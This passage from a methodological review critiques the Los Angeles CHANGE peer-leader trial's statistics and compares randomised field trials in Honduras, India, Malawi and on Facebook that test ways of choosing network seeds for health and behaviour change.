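Popular people are more likely to be exposed, so the analysis has to correct for this. If a coin flip decides whether each of the nine people receives training, Ana, who has four contacts, has a 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, chance of being exposed. One of Gia's contacts, who knows only Gia, has a 50% chance. A plain comparison of exposed and unexposed people would therefore compare well-connected people with isolated ones. The usual correction weights each person by one divided by the probability of the exposure they had. Ana counts about once if she is exposed and 16 times if she is not. The correction is right on average, but a few people with very large weights can make the estimate from a single trial inaccurate.

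The method also depends on an accurate exposure map. Ben has no tie to Ana, so he is unexposed by this definition when she is trained, yet the message can reach him through their mutual friends. The recorded ties may also be wrong. In the first three Los Angeles pilots, people with no recorded path to a leader heard from leaders about as often as the leaders' own contacts did, so an exposure map built from those networks would have put many people in the wrong category.

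### Following each leader's contacts

A different design avoids mapping the network. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Key Influencers using an Egocentric Network-based Randomized Design*, describe how it works. Researchers recruit potential leaders who have little to do with one another, ask each to name some contacts, and train a random half of the leaders. They then compare the contacts of trained leaders with the contacts of untrained ones. The contacts themselves receive no training, so a difference between them measures the leaders' influence. (It is safest to collect the names before the lottery, since training might change whom a leader names.)

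He and colleagues apply their method to STEP into Action, a trial with 227 people in Baltimore who injected drugs, to find which kinds of leader influence their contacts most. The participants brought in 424 contacts, and 114 of the participants received training. After 18 months, the contacts of trained middle-aged leaders with a college education scored about 1.0 lower on a scale of injecting risk than the contacts of similar untrained leaders, whose contacts scored 2.0. For young leaders with a high school education, the difference was only 0.16 and could easily be due to chance.

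Recruiting leaders on this basis would be premature, because the estimate for each of the six combinations of age and education is based on an average of 19 trained leaders. In He and colleagues' simulations, which had 5,000 leaders with five contacts each, the test correctly separated the best of four subgroups from the rest 82% to 89% of the time. Detecting any difference among the subgroups was easier, succeeding at least 97% of the time.

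The design assumes that nobody named by one leader also has a tie to another. Weinstein and Nevo calculate how far off the estimate is if some do. Suppose half of the leaders receive training, every contact has a hidden tie to one other potential leader, and a trained friend affects everyone equally. Half of the contacts in the comparison group then have a trained friend, so the estimated influence is half of the true value. If one contact in five has such a tie, the estimate is 10% too low. Researchers seldom know how many ties they have missed, so Weinstein and Nevo recompute the result for a range of plausible numbers. For HPTN 037, a trial of peer education among people who inject drugs, they find that ignoring hidden ties may have led researchers to underestimate the leaders' influence on their contacts.

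This assumption would fail badly at a drop-in centre, where most people are within a few ties of each other. The design also measures leaders one at a time, but the case for CHANGE is about how they work as a set. The trial could show that Ana and Ben are both influential, but not that they influence the same four people.

### Evidence about one method from another

Some methods of choosing leaders involve chance, and Chin and colleagues use this to learn more from each network. If two methods could both have picked the same leaders, the result from those leaders is evidence about both methods.

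With one seed in the nine-person network, random choice picks each person with probability 1/9. Friend targeting picks Ana with probability 2/9, because each of her four contacts has a 1/9 chance of being asked for a friend and names her half the time. Ben and Gia also have a probability of 2/9, and each of the other six has 1/18. An experiment on many copies of this network could use only random seeds and still estimate how friend targeting would have done. Researchers would give double weight to the results when Ana, Ben or Gia was the seed, and half weight to the rest. At p = 0.5, this gives an expected reach of 3.37 people for friend targeting, compared with 3.23 for random choice.

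Reweighting can make an experiment much more precise. For the networks of 150 Chinese villages with two seeds each, Chin and colleagues calculate that a reweighted experiment comparing random choice with friend targeting would be as informative as one with about 626 villages and no reweighting. If every village received random seeds, the equivalent would still be about 386 villages. These figures assume that the choice of seeds does not affect the outcome. The gain shrinks as the number of seeds grows, because the two methods then rarely pick the same set of seeds.

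Reweighting doesn't help with a method that always picks the same people, such as taking those with the highest degree. In a network of 80 people there are about 60 trillion possible groups of 12 leaders, and a random draw will practically never produce the 12 most popular. CHANGE does involve chance, but reweighting could add little to the Los Angeles trial because each network had 10 or more leaders and the popularity arm used a fixed rule.

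### Three networks per arm

The Los Angeles team compared whole groups, which was the right choice for a programme meant to spread. But it could also have randomised the order in which each centre hosted the three arms. Without randomisation, any other change at a centre between rounds could be mistaken for an effect of the leaders.

Even if a lottery had assigned the networks to the two arms, there would have been too few networks for a firm conclusion. A randomisation test assumes that the method of choosing leaders made no difference, so each network would have had the same outcome in either arm. Researchers then recalculate the difference between the arms for every way the lottery could have turned out, and the p-value is the share of these differences at least as large as the observed one. With two arms at three centres, the lottery could have turned out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. Even if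 the AI arm had done better at every centre, swapping every assignment would give an equally large difference in the other direction, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. By this report's own calculation, then, no result from three centres could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. At least six centres would be needed, which would give a smallest possible p-value of 2/64, or about 0.03.

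Rice and colleagues obtained their p-value of 0.03 from models that treat each participant as a separate piece of evidence. They describe adjusting for which centre people used, but no other allowance for similarity among people in the same network. Such similarity is likely in any group of friends, and a peer-led programme tries to increase it.

The design effect measures how much information this similarity costs. With m people in each network and a correlation of ρ between the outcomes of any two of them, it is

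1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

The nine networks had about 79 people each. If ρ is 0.02, an assumption rather than an estimate from the trial, the design effect is 1 + 78 × 0.02, or about 2.6. The 713 participants then carry as much information as about 280 unrelated people. This calculation is also this reference's own, and the result depends heavily on ρ. It would be about 400 people if ρ were 0.01 and about 145 if ρ were 0.05.

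The AI arm's odds ratio for anal sex without a condom has an interval from 0.49 to 0.98, which leaves little room for such a correction. About 46 people per network answered this question at three months. With that number and a correlation of 0.02, the interval would widen to roughly 0.43 to 1.11. A correlation of only about 0.003 would bring its upper end to 1. The relevant correlation is between people's changes over time, after the model's adjustments, and it may be lower than the correlation between their answers. Rice and colleagues report outcomes by arm and not by network, so readers can't check whether all three AI networks improved or one accounts for most of the change.

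Networks at the same centre may also have influenced each other, since a leader from an earlier round could still have been around when the next one began. Rice and colleagues say that few young people returned in a later round, but those who did could still talk to the new participants. If an observation round followed a round with leaders, any such influence would make the leaders' effect look smaller than it was.

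### Significant in one arm, not in the other

Part of the case for CHANGE is that the AI arm improved significantly relative to the observation arm while the popularity arm did not. This doesn't show that the AI arm did better than the popularity arm, because two nearly identical results can have p-values on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

Dividing the AI arm's odds ratio by the popularity arm's (0.69/0.80) compares the two arms directly and gives about 0.86. Based on the published intervals, and allowing for the observation arm that both ratios share, the 95% interval for this figure is roughly 0.59 to 1.26, even before any correction for similarity within networks. AI-chosen leaders could therefore have been much better than popular ones or somewhat worse.

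The team's direct comparison of the two arms at one month is of the right kind, but the researchers picked it after the fact.

### Other explanations and the team's replies

Both arms with leaders started with higher rates of anal sex without a condom than the observation arm, and their rates then fell. If chance had pushed those starting rates up, they would have tended to fall anyway, and the adjustments in the team's models can't fully correct for that. The results for vaginal sex count against this explanation, since the AI arm started with the lowest rate and still had the largest fall.

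The first 54 people in the popularity arm answered a different question about condoms, which makes the comparison between AI-chosen and popular leaders less reliable. The different question can't explain the AI arm's improvement over the observation arm, because neither arm includes these people. Repeating the analysis without them would show how much it matters, but would leave the popularity arm with two networks. Neither of the team's reports on the main results includes such an analysis.

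Dropout was also heaviest in the popularity arm. Rice and colleagues respond that young people at drop-in centres are much harder to follow than those in shelters or those who have recently run away, and that another study of drop-in clients retained a similar share of its participants. So the dropout was normal for this population, but it could still bias the comparison between arms.

The AI and observation arms each lacked answers from 99 people at three months. Suppose 24% of those missing from the observation arm had had anal sex without a condom, the same share as among those who answered. To cancel the AI arm's advantage in the raw figures, the share among its missing people would have to be about 48%, compared with 17.5% of those in that arm who answered. Such a large gap seems unlikely, but a much smaller one would be enough to make the result lose statistical significance.

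All the behavioural outcomes are self-reported. Rice and colleagues expect any under-reporting of risk to be similar across the arms, but acknowledge that they can't guarantee this without randomisation. Randomisation wouldn't fully solve the problem, because after leaders have spent weeks telling their friends that condoms are normal, people may be more reluctant to admit going without one, even if their behaviour hasn't changed. This casts more doubt on the comparison with the observation arm than on the comparison between AI-chosen and popular leaders, who gave their friends the same message.

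The trial had four outcomes and two arms with leaders, so there were eight tests of whether an arm changed differently from the observation arm. In the full model, one of the eight has a p-value below 0.05. If the tests were independent and the programme had no effect, the chance of at least one such result would be about 34%. Rice and colleagues do not correct for this, and they don't name a primary outcome in the journal article. A simple correction would require a p-value below about 0.006, and theirs was 0.03.

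The trial therefore gives a reason to test CHANGE again, and some reason to think that peer leaders can reduce risk in this population. It can't establish that leaders chosen by the algorithm are better than leaders chosen by their number of friends.

### A more convincing trial

A trial's ability to detect an effect depends most on the number of networks. Suppose 24% of people in networks without leaders report anal sex without a condom after three months, and leaders reduce this to 17.5%, close to the rates in Los Angeles. With 46 people per network at follow-up and a correlation of 0.02 between people in the same network, a trial would need about 25 networks in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Following up all 79 people in each network would reduce this only to about 20, and the trial would need at least about 12 networks in each arm however many people each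 network had.

Comparing two ways of choosing leaders is harder, because the difference between them is probably smaller than the difference between leaders and no leaders. If the rate were 17.5% with AI-chosen leaders and 20.75% with popular ones, which would be half the difference between leaders and no leaders, each arm would need about 95 networks. Adjusting for people's answers at the start and comparing networks at the same centre would reduce this number, perhaps by a lot. A trial on this scale would still have to involve many cities, but it is feasible, since researchers in Malawi compared ways of choosing farmers in 200 villages.

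Such a trial should include an arm with randomly chosen leaders. The Los Angeles trial had none, so even if CHANGE had clearly done better than choosing the most popular people, we would not have known whether its calculations were needed or whether any spread-out group would do. This matters because, in theory, random seeds can do almost as well as the best ones in many networks. It would be fair to give the random arm a few extra leaders, paid for with the money saved on interviews. An arm without leaders is also necessary, because behaviour can improve just as much without them, as it did in the five-country trial.

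In every arm, the researchers should map the whole network before the lottery and record whom each method would have chosen. Networks where CHANGE and popularity pick nearly the same people contribute little to the comparison. Chin and colleagues show how to plan an experiment around the groups of seeds that best distinguish two methods. In their simulations, confidence intervals can be too narrow with 50 villages but are about right with 150. Trainers and surveyors shouldn't know how the leaders were chosen, so that they treat every arm alike.

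The team should name the main outcome in advance, and laboratory tests for sexually transmitted infections would be a more reliable measure than self-reports. Records from the mobile testing unit could replace people's memory of their last HIV test. The surveys should also ask participants whether they heard from a leader, and if so, which one and when. The counts of conversations that DiGuiseppi and colleagues analysed don't show this. Without this information, a trial can show that one method works better but not why.

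### What a platform could measure

Much of this would be easy for a social media platform. It already records people's ties, their messages and when each message arrives. It can randomly assign thousands of groups instead of nine, and repeat the experiment a month later. It would also lose track of few people as long as they kept using their accounts.

Even on a large platform, users form one connected network, so any division into groups leaves many ties between groups, and influence spreads along them. Reweighting past campaigns is also of limited use. Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Influence Maximization with Steady-State Guarantees* that in a large network any particular set of seeds is so unlikely to appear in the records that its weight would be extremely unstable.

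They propose to learn how people respond to the number of active contacts they have, and then to simulate how many active contacts each person would have for any set of seeds. To simplify the calculation, they replace the random number of active contacts with its average. Suppose one active contact is worth 1 to someone, two are worth 1.5, and the person has two contacts who are each independently active with probability 0.1. The average number of active contacts is 0.2, so the shortcut gives 0.2, while the exact expected value is 0.195. If each contact is active with probability 0.5, the shortcut gives 1 and the exact value is 0.875. The shortcut therefore works best when messages seldom pass along a tie. It also assumes that each further contact adds no more than the one before, so it doesn't cover behaviours that people adopt only after hearing from several friends.

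Cao and colleagues mainly ask what a platform should try to increase. In one of their examples, a campaign can reach three people who each gain 0.1 from it or two people who each gain 1. A platform that counted only reach would choose the first option, although the second does almost seven times as much good. Messages can also do harm, for instance by taking up the attention of people who already know the information. The researchers tested their method on real networks but with simulated outcomes, so they had values for these gains and losses, which a platform would have to find out.

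Clicks and shares are a poor guide to such values. A platform has no record of most of what the Los Angeles team cared about, including friendships that exist only in person, which were common at the drop-in centres, and whether anyone used a condom. It would have to ask its users, and some would not answer or would not tell the truth.

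## Randomised trials that compare ways of choosing whom to target

Since 2012, several research teams have randomly assigned whole villages or residential buildings to different ways of choosing seeds. Each trial had at least three times as many networks per arm as the Los Angeles trial. Most also included a comparison with randomly chosen seeds, which makes it possible to tell whether careful selection works better than random selection. The trials dealt with vitamins, vaccination, farming and infant care instead of HIV, and most tested rules simple enough to use without software.

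### Friends of random villagers

Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, tested friend targeting in 32 villages in rural Honduras. They first mapped the networks by asking the 5,773 participants to pick out their spouses, siblings and friends from photographs. They introduced two products, multivitamins and chlorine for purifying drinking water. For each product, they randomly assigned nine villages to have random villagers as seeds, nine to have randomly chosen friends of random villagers, and nine to have the people named most often as contacts. The remaining five villages did not get that product. Seeds made up 5% of each village, and neither the villagers nor the data collectors knew how the seeds had been chosen.

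Each seed received the product, instructions and four tickets to give to people outside the household. A local shop exchanged each ticket for the same product at a nominal price, and whoever redeemed one got four more tickets to pass on. Counting tickets avoids the problems of self-reported behaviour, but it doesn't show whether anyone used the product at home.

| Seeds | Multivitamin tickets redeemed | Chlorine tickets redeemed |
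|---|---|---|
| Friends of random villagers | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| Random villagers | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| Most-named villagers | 61.0% | 55.9% |

Friend targeting raised the redemption of multivitamin tickets by 12% compared with random seeds (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 17.9%). That interval treats tickets as independent, even though the tickets in a village passed between people who knew one another. With about 150 tickets per village, a correlation of roughly 0.03 between tickets from the same village would make the interval include zero. For the difference between the most-named villagers and random ones, a correlation below 0.01 would make the interval include zero. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the most-named villagers make worse seeds than random ones, though it gives no sign that they make better ones.

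Kim and colleagues also fitted a model that allows for differences between villages. In it, people redeemed the seeds' own tickets 1.65 times as fast under friend targeting as under random targeting (1.10 to 2.47). For the second set of tickets, which the first redeemers handed out, the ratio was only 1.15, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The gain is therefore clear only among people who got a ticket directly from a seed.

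The tickets also limited what popularity could achieve. The most-named seeds were named by 2.2 times as many people as random seeds were, and the friends of random villagers by 1.4 times as many. But a seed with twenty friends received four tickets, the same as a seed with five. Popular people might do better in a programme that relies on word of mouth, which has no such limit. Kim and colleagues instead suggest that the most-named seeds did poorly because popular people tend to be friends with one another and so reach the same part of the village. Friends of random villagers are also well connected, but more spread out.

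Neither explanation accounts for the chlorine result, where all three rules did equally well. Villagers already used chlorine for washing clothes, and purifying water with it takes several steps, so adopting it meant learning something new and changing a habit. Kim and colleagues suggest that people needed encouragement from several contacts before adopting chlorine for this purpose. The researchers had chosen the two products partly because they expected them to spread differently, which makes this explanation more credible than one invented afterwards. Still, with nine villages per rule, the vitamin result could be partly luck, or the trial could have missed a modest effect on chlorine uptake.

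### More evidence on friend targeting

Friend targeting makes well-connected seeds more likely but does not guarantee them. Eight of the Honduran villages had friend-targeted seeds for one product and random seeds for the other. Chin and colleagues found that the random seeds were better connected in three of these villages.

Chin and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments that had used only random seeds. In one, Chinese rice farmers received intensive marketing for crop insurance. In the other, students in US schools took a public stand against bullying and other conflict. Chin and colleagues reweighted the results to estimate how friend targeting would have done. They found no measurable gain from it in either experiment, though this kind of analysis could miss a small one.

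Popularity did seem to matter in the school programme. *Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change* (Shakya, Stafford and colleagues, 2017) reports that the programme reduced conflict most when it worked through the 10% of students most often named as friends. A randomly chosen friend is somewhat more likely than a random student to be in that group but usually isn't, so friend targeting may be too imprecise a way to find these students.

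In *Algorithms for Seeding Social Networks Can Enhance the Adoption of a Public Health Intervention in Urban India* (2022), Alexander, Forastiere and colleagues tested a variation in Mumbai. They mapped the ties among 2,491 women in 50 residential buildings and promoted iron-fortified salt, which helps to prevent anaemia. A lottery assigned each building to random seeds, friends of random women, pairs of a random woman and one of her friends, or no seeds. Both friend targeting and pairs increased adoption. Pairs make sense if people need to hear from more than one contact, since two friends often have other friends in common. But each group had only about 12 buildings, not many more than the nine villages per rule in Honduras.

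The largest test involved 24,702 people in 176 villages in another part of Honduras. Over 22 months, health workers visited selected households monthly to teach them about pregnancy, newborn care and the treatment of childhood illness. In 22 villages no household received the visits, and in another 22 every household did. In the other 132, the researchers varied the share of households visited, from 5% to 75%, and whether they were chosen at random or by friend targeting, with 11 villages for each combination.

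*Induction of Social Contagion for Diverse Outcomes in Structured Experiments in Isolated Villages* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reports that friend targeting reduced the number of households the programme had to visit to reach a given level of uptake across the village. Across 117 measures of knowledge, attitudes and practice, knowledge spread more easily than behaviour. The trial is the best evidence so far for friend targeting because it covered so many villages. It also suggests that a programme can inform a seed's friends without changing what they do, as the Los Angeles pilots had already shown.

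### Changing the network by using it

Influence maximisation assumes that social ties do not change while the message spreads. Papamichalis, Forastiere and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Educational Intervention Re-Wires Social Interactions in Isolated Village Networks*, which covered 110 of the 176 villages and left out those with friend targeting. They mapped who asked whom for health advice before the programme and again two years later.

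In villages where 5% to 30% of households received visits, people in those households had about 13% fewer health-advice ties than they would have had otherwise. The ties they lost were mainly with people outside the programme. In villages without visits, 64% of advice ties lasted the two years. The odds in Papamichalis and colleagues imply that the share was about 57% for ties from a visited person to an unvisited one, and about 53% for ties from an unvisited person to a visited one. Ties between two visited people became more durable. Where at least half of the households received visits, visited people gained ties instead.

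Papamichalis and colleagues suggest that visited people became more self-reliant or more selective about whose advice they trusted. This could be a problem for peer-led programmes, which usually train a small share of the group and depend on the leaders' ties to everyone else. But the visited households received lessons and did not agree to a weekly target for conversations with friends. Peer leaders who have such targets may keep their ties, or even gain some. Mapping the network again after training would show whether leaders lose, keep or gain ties.

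### Asking villagers whom to tell

Jeffrey Kelly found his first peer leaders by asking bartenders who was popular. In two trials in India, Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues similarly asked villagers who was good at spreading news (*Using Gossips to Spread Information*, 2018).

The first trial covered 213 villages in the state of Karnataka. The researchers told three or five households in each village about a free phone call that would earn the caller a cash prize or a mobile phone. In a third of the villages they picked these households at random, in another third they picked respected village elders, and in the rest they picked people whom other villagers had named as good spreaders of news. An average of 8.1 households per village called when the researchers had picked at random, 6.9 when they had picked elders and 11.7 when they had picked the villagers' nominees.

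The nominees' lead over random seeds was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). Half of all the villages produced three calls or fewer, so a few with dozens of calls strongly influenced the averages. Banerjee and colleagues also excluded one village from the random arm because a seed there had put up posters and 106 households called. Including that village raises the random arm's average to about 9.5 calls and reduces the nominees' raw lead from 3.6 calls to about 2.2. They report that their adjusted estimate stays similar but becomes noisier.

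The researchers put more weight on another comparison. Some nominees became seeds by chance in the other two arms, and villages with at least one nominee among their seeds made 65% more calls than villages with none (p = 0.04). This is better evidence that nominees are good at spreading news. But an organiser deciding whether to spend time collecting nominations needs the first comparison, because a random draw will sometimes include a nominee anyway.

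The second trial tested the idea on childhood vaccination in 521 villages in the state of Haryana. In most villages, the researchers asked 17 randomly chosen households to name either good spreaders of news, people whom others trust, or people who were both. The six people with the most nominations became seeds. In the remaining villages, the seeds were the heads of six randomly chosen households. Every month for a year, all seeds received a text message and a phone call about the next vaccination camp.

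When seeds were chosen at random, about 18 children received a vaccine at a typical monthly camp. When seeds were people named as good at spreading news, 4.9 more children did, an increase of 27% (p = 0.05; the abstract gives 22%). The effect was stable throughout the year, and nurses recorded the vaccinations on tablets, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Trusted people brought in 1.8 more children than random seeds, and people named as both trusted and good at spreading news brought in 2.4 more. Neither figure differs clearly from zero or from 4.9. Asking about trust therefore had no clear benefit, even though trust presumably matters in decisions about vaccination.

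### How people know who spreads news

Nominations work, surprisingly, even though people know little about their own network. In the Karnataka villages, almost half of those asked could not even guess whether two other villagers had a tie. Banerjee and colleagues show that people can make useful nominations without knowing about such ties.

Suppose that news starts with person i, and that in each of T rounds everyone who has heard it tells each contact with probability q. Diffusion centrality is the total number of times that anyone can expect to hear it. In symbols, if g is the table of ties, with a 1 for each tie and a 0 otherwise, it is the i-th entry of

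(qg + (qg)² + … + (qg)ᵀ) · 1,

where the final 1 is a column of ones that adds up each row.

In the nine-person network from the earlier examples, with q = 0.5 and two rounds, Ana scores 4, one of the contacts she shares with Ben scores 3, and Gia scores 1.5. Gia and the shared contact have two ties each, but the shared contact scores higher because their friends know many more people. With only one round, a person's score is proportional to their number of ties.

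The same table records how often each person hears news from everyone else. If news comes with the name of the person it started with ("Ana says the price of rice will go up"), a listener can rank people just by noticing how often their names come up. Banerjee and colleagues prove that if news spreads readily enough, every listener's ranking eventually matches the ranking by diffusion centrality. If news tends to die out quickly, people mostly hear about those close to them and may name the wrong seeds. The same can happen where a village is divided, for example by caste.

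Network position may not be the main reason nominations worked. After the first trial, the researchers mapped social ties in most of the villages where seeds had been chosen at random. When they accounted for the seeds' centrality, the advantage of having a nominee among them hardly shrank. In Haryana, 46% of the people named as good spreaders of news said they interacted with others very often, compared with 26% of random seeds. Villagers may have been naming people who like to talk, which a map of ties doesn't show, so an algorithm like CHANGE can't use it.

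Nominations rate people one at a time, so they can favour people with the same contacts. In the nine-person network, the top names would be Ana and Ben, who know the same four people. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2014) note in an earlier version of *Using Gossips to Spread Information* that their evidence comes from communities of about a thousand people. In a network of a million accounts, nobody can be expected to know who spreads news best.

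The Haryana trial also bears on the theorem that a few more random seeds can match the best ones. In some villages, a third or two thirds of the families who had already been to a camp (about 34 or 68 families) received text reminders. The reminders had no detectable effect on attendance, while six well-chosen seeds did. Banerjee and colleagues take this as evidence against the theorem's assumptions, particularly the assumption that a single contact is enough. But the families were only reminded about their own child's next vaccine, whereas the seeds had agreed to act as ambassadors for the programme. The result might have been much better if 68 random families had also agreed to be ambassadors.

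### Choosing farmers with a model

In Malawi, Beaman and colleagues mapped the networks of 200 villages and used models of how a farming technique spreads to identify the seed farmers who would, in theory, bring about the most adoption. They randomly assigned each village to get seeds chosen by these models or by one of two simpler methods. In one, a government agricultural adviser chose the farmers, as usual. In the other, the researchers used the distance between homes as a stand-in for the network.

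Over three years, more farmers adopted the technique in villages where a model had chosen the seed farmers. The pattern of adoption suggested that the technique spread by complex contagion, in which people adopt something only after hearing about it from several others. If so, adoption can stall when seed farmers are poorly chosen, because nobody outside their immediate circle hears about the technique from enough people. Beaman and colleagues add in the 2018 working paper that cheaper methods could achieve some of the same gains.

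This is the clearest sign in any of these trials that calculation can help. However, no group in the trial had randomly chosen seeds. The models did better than an adviser's judgement and a crude measure of distance, but the trial can't show whether either of those is better than chance. Chin and colleagues point out that reweighting can't fill this gap, because the methods for choosing seeds don't involve chance.

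### When a few people hold most of the ties

The shape of the network may partly determine whether popular seeds do well or badly in a trial. Hsiao and Christakis have tested their idea that concentrated ties make popular seeds less effective, especially when people need reinforcement.

They first show this in a simulation of 100 people with an average of seven ties each. The ten people with the most ties adopt a behaviour at the start, and everyone else adopts once at least 15% of their contacts have. For example, someone with six contacts needs one of them to adopt, while someone with seven needs two. Everyone eventually adopts when ties form at random, but adoption stalls at little more than half of the people when the same number of ties is concentrated on a few.

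For evidence from real villages, Hsiao and Christakis reanalysed the trial by Kim and colleagues, looking at villages where the seeds were the people named most often. Among the nine that received chlorine, fewer people redeemed tickets where ties were more concentrated. Among the nine that received multivitamins, redemption rose slightly with concentration, mainly because of a single village. Where ties were more concentrated, popular seeds also had a smaller advantage over random ones for chlorine, but not for multivitamins.

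This fits the theory, but nine villages per product are very few, and villages with concentrated ties may differ from others in ways that also affect adoption. Hsiao and Christakis checked network size and a few other characteristics and found no sign of this. They didn't measure how much encouragement each product needed. From chlorine's lower uptake and what Kim's team had expected, they inferred that it needed more, but people may also have turned it down for other reasons, such as the taste.

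In further simulations they varied both the concentration of ties and the threshold for adoption. According to their regression, raising their measure of concentration by one unit changes the lead of popular seeds over random ones by

0.183 − 1.491 × threshold,

where 1 stands for the whole population. At a threshold of 0.1, the lead grows by about 3 percentage points. At 0.2 it shrinks by about 12 points. The turning point is at a threshold of about 0.12, so for news and other things that people take up easily, concentration can even favour popular seeds. With thresholds much above 0.2, the behaviour hardly spread at all.

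Popular seeds can still be better than random ones when their lead shrinks. The argument is mostly about where popular seeds will do less well than expected, and an organiser with a concentrated network might do worse by choosing seeds at random. Hsiao and Christakis did not test friend targeting.

Their explanation differs from the Los Angeles team's, which blamed the poor reach of its popularity pilot partly on ties between leaders. In the simulations, popular seeds did better when they were tied to each other, because they reinforced the behaviour among themselves and then passed it on. When popular people were tied mainly to people with few ties, the behaviour reached many of those people once and spread no further. The two explanations are compatible if overlap is wasteful for news but useful for habits, as with Ana and Ben. The village results hint at this. Where popular people had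 more ties to one another, fewer people redeemed multivitamin tickets, but it made no difference for chlorine.

The seeds' task may matter as well. Chami, Kontoleon and colleagues (2017), in *Diffusion of treatment in social networks and mass drug administration*, followed volunteers who delivered deworming drugs from door to door in 17 Ugandan villages. Volunteers whose friends mostly knew one another reached an estimated 78% of households, compared with 69% for those whose friends were least likely to know one another. The number of ties a volunteer had did not make a difference. In 85% of the households that the volunteers missed, nobody had heard that drugs were available, so the news hardly spread by itself. The volunteers were not randomly assigned, so the villages may have differed in other ways.

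### Which rules did better than chance

The table sets the results side by side. It includes the Malawian trial, although its comparison was not with random seeds.

| Rule and place | Behaviour | Result | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend targeting, Honduras (32 villages) | Taking up multivitamins | Better than random | Fairly uncertain, with nine villages per rule |
| Friend targeting, Honduras (32 villages) | Purifying water with chlorine | No detectable difference | A modest effect is possible |
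| Most-named people, Honduras (32 villages) | Both products | No better than random | Tickets limited the value of having many ties |
| Friend targeting, Honduras (176 villages) | Maternal and child health | Fewer households needed | The strongest evidence, clearer for knowledge than for behaviour |
| Friend targeting and pairs of friends, Mumbai | Using iron-fortified salt | Both increased adoption | Moderate, with about 12 buildings per group |
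| Friend targeting, China and US schools | Buying crop insurance, reducing conflict | No measurable gain | Reanalysis of trials with random seeds |
| Villagers' nominees, Karnataka | Making a free phone call | 3.6 more calls than random | Weak (p = 0.19) |
| Village elders, Karnataka | Making a free phone call | No better than random | Wide margin of error |
| Villagers' nominees, Haryana | Having children vaccinated | 27% more children than random | Moderate (p = 0.05), with 521 villages |
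| Seeds chosen by a model, Malawi | Using a new farming technique | Better than two simpler methods | Many villages, but no random seeds |

Choosing seeds carefully usually helps a little, but no rule has been best everywhere. The gains are clearest for things that people readily accept, such as vitamins or a trip to a vaccination camp. For behaviour that takes more persuasion, the Malawian trial found a benefit from choosing seeds with that difficulty in mind. The chlorine trial tested rules that ignored the difficulty and found no benefit.

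These results partly support the Los Angeles team's view that popularity is a weak basis for choosing leaders. Neither the Hondurans named most often nor the respected elders in Karnataka did better than randomly chosen seeds. But in US schools the most popular students seem to have had the most influence, and in Los Angeles popular leaders did about as well as AI-chosen ones by the third month. Popularity probably works better in some groups than in others, and a drop-in centre has little in common with a Honduran village or a school.

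There are two reasons to expect only a small difference between the arms in Los Angeles. First, the team trained 15% to 20% of each group, while the seeds were 5% of the village in the first Honduran trial and about 2% of households in Karnataka. Shakya and colleagues point out that the larger the share of people chosen, the less the friends of random people differ from random people. The same should hold for other rules, since any two large groups of leaders from the same centre will overlap. Second, condom use is probably a behaviour that needs reinforcement, more like purifying water than taking vitamins, and CHANGE makes no allowance for this.

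### Has anyone else tested an optimising algorithm?

The trial in Malawi also tested influence maximisation in a broad sense, because the researchers looked for the seeds that would maximise adoption under a model. They compared them with seeds chosen by simpler methods, in far more networks than the Los Angeles team had. But they had complete maps of the villages and chose the seeds only once. There appears to be no other randomised trial of software that, like CHANGE, works from a partial map and plans again after each training session. In 2020, Chin and colleagues noted that some newer methods with theoretical guarantees, including the one by Eckles and colleagues, had not yet been tested in a field experiment either.

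Neal, Neal and colleagues (2026) go further in *Selecting key opinion leaders under practical challenges*, writing that they know of no experiment that compares strategies for picking a team of leaders while keeping the programme the same. The trials in Malawi, Honduras and Los Angeles did compare strategies in this way, so the statement is too strong unless it refers only to the measures that Neal and colleagues use. But they are right that there is little evidence on whether the teams that such software recommends do better in practice.

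### Leaders who can't or won't serve

The best-placed people are often unavailable. In one project, school principals held influential positions in the network, but the researchers left them out because the principals had too little time and too much power over the teachers. In another school, two of the most influential teachers declined. When a leader drops out, the best replacement depends on who remains.

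Neal and colleagues have written a free program, KOLaide, that lets organisers exclude or require particular people and compare teams of different sizes. It has two measures of how well a team covers the network. The first, for spreading information, is the share of other people within a chosen number of steps of a leader. The second, for changing behaviour, is the share with direct ties to at least a chosen number of leaders. In the nine-person network, Ana and Gia score best on the first measure, while Ana and Ben score best on the second if that number is set at two. Organisers therefore have to decide which kind of spread they expect before they can use the program to choose a team.

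The program also combines coverage with cost and diversity, the share of relevant subgroups that have a member on the team. With the default settings, a team's score is

(0.9 × coverage + 0.1 × diversity) ÷ (number of leaders)^0.9.

In an example with 26 people in three roles, the highest-scoring team is a pair that covers 88% of the others and two of the three roles. It scores 0.46. A team of four that covered everyone and all three roles would score 0.29, and even a pair that covered little more than half of the group would score higher than that. The default settings strongly favour the smallest team allowed, which suits a school where every leader takes time away from teaching. A programme that follows Kelly's advice to train 15% of the population should decide on the number of leaders first and use the score only to compare teams of that size.

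## Experiments on platforms and with software agents

The trials described so far all depended on people who agreed to talk to others. A social media platform can do part of that work itself by showing users what their friends have done, choosing which strangers' comments they read, or suggesting new ties. Programs can also join a group and act as members. Researchers have tested each of these in randomised experiments, some with millions of people. The outcomes are usually much narrower than in the trials of peer leaders, often just a click or a move in a short game.

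### A voting reminder with friends' faces

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a reminder to vote. It included a link to find a polling place, a button marked "I Voted", a count of the users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had done so. About 611,000 randomly chosen users saw the same reminder without the pictures, and another 613,000 saw no reminder. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, matched 6.3 million users to public records to find out who had actually voted. The table gives their results, with intervals calculated from their standard errors.

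| Comparison | Difference in turnout (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder with faces, against no reminder | +0.39 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Reminder with faces, against reminder without | +0.39 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Reminder without faces, against no reminder | 0.00 | −0.55 to 0.55 |

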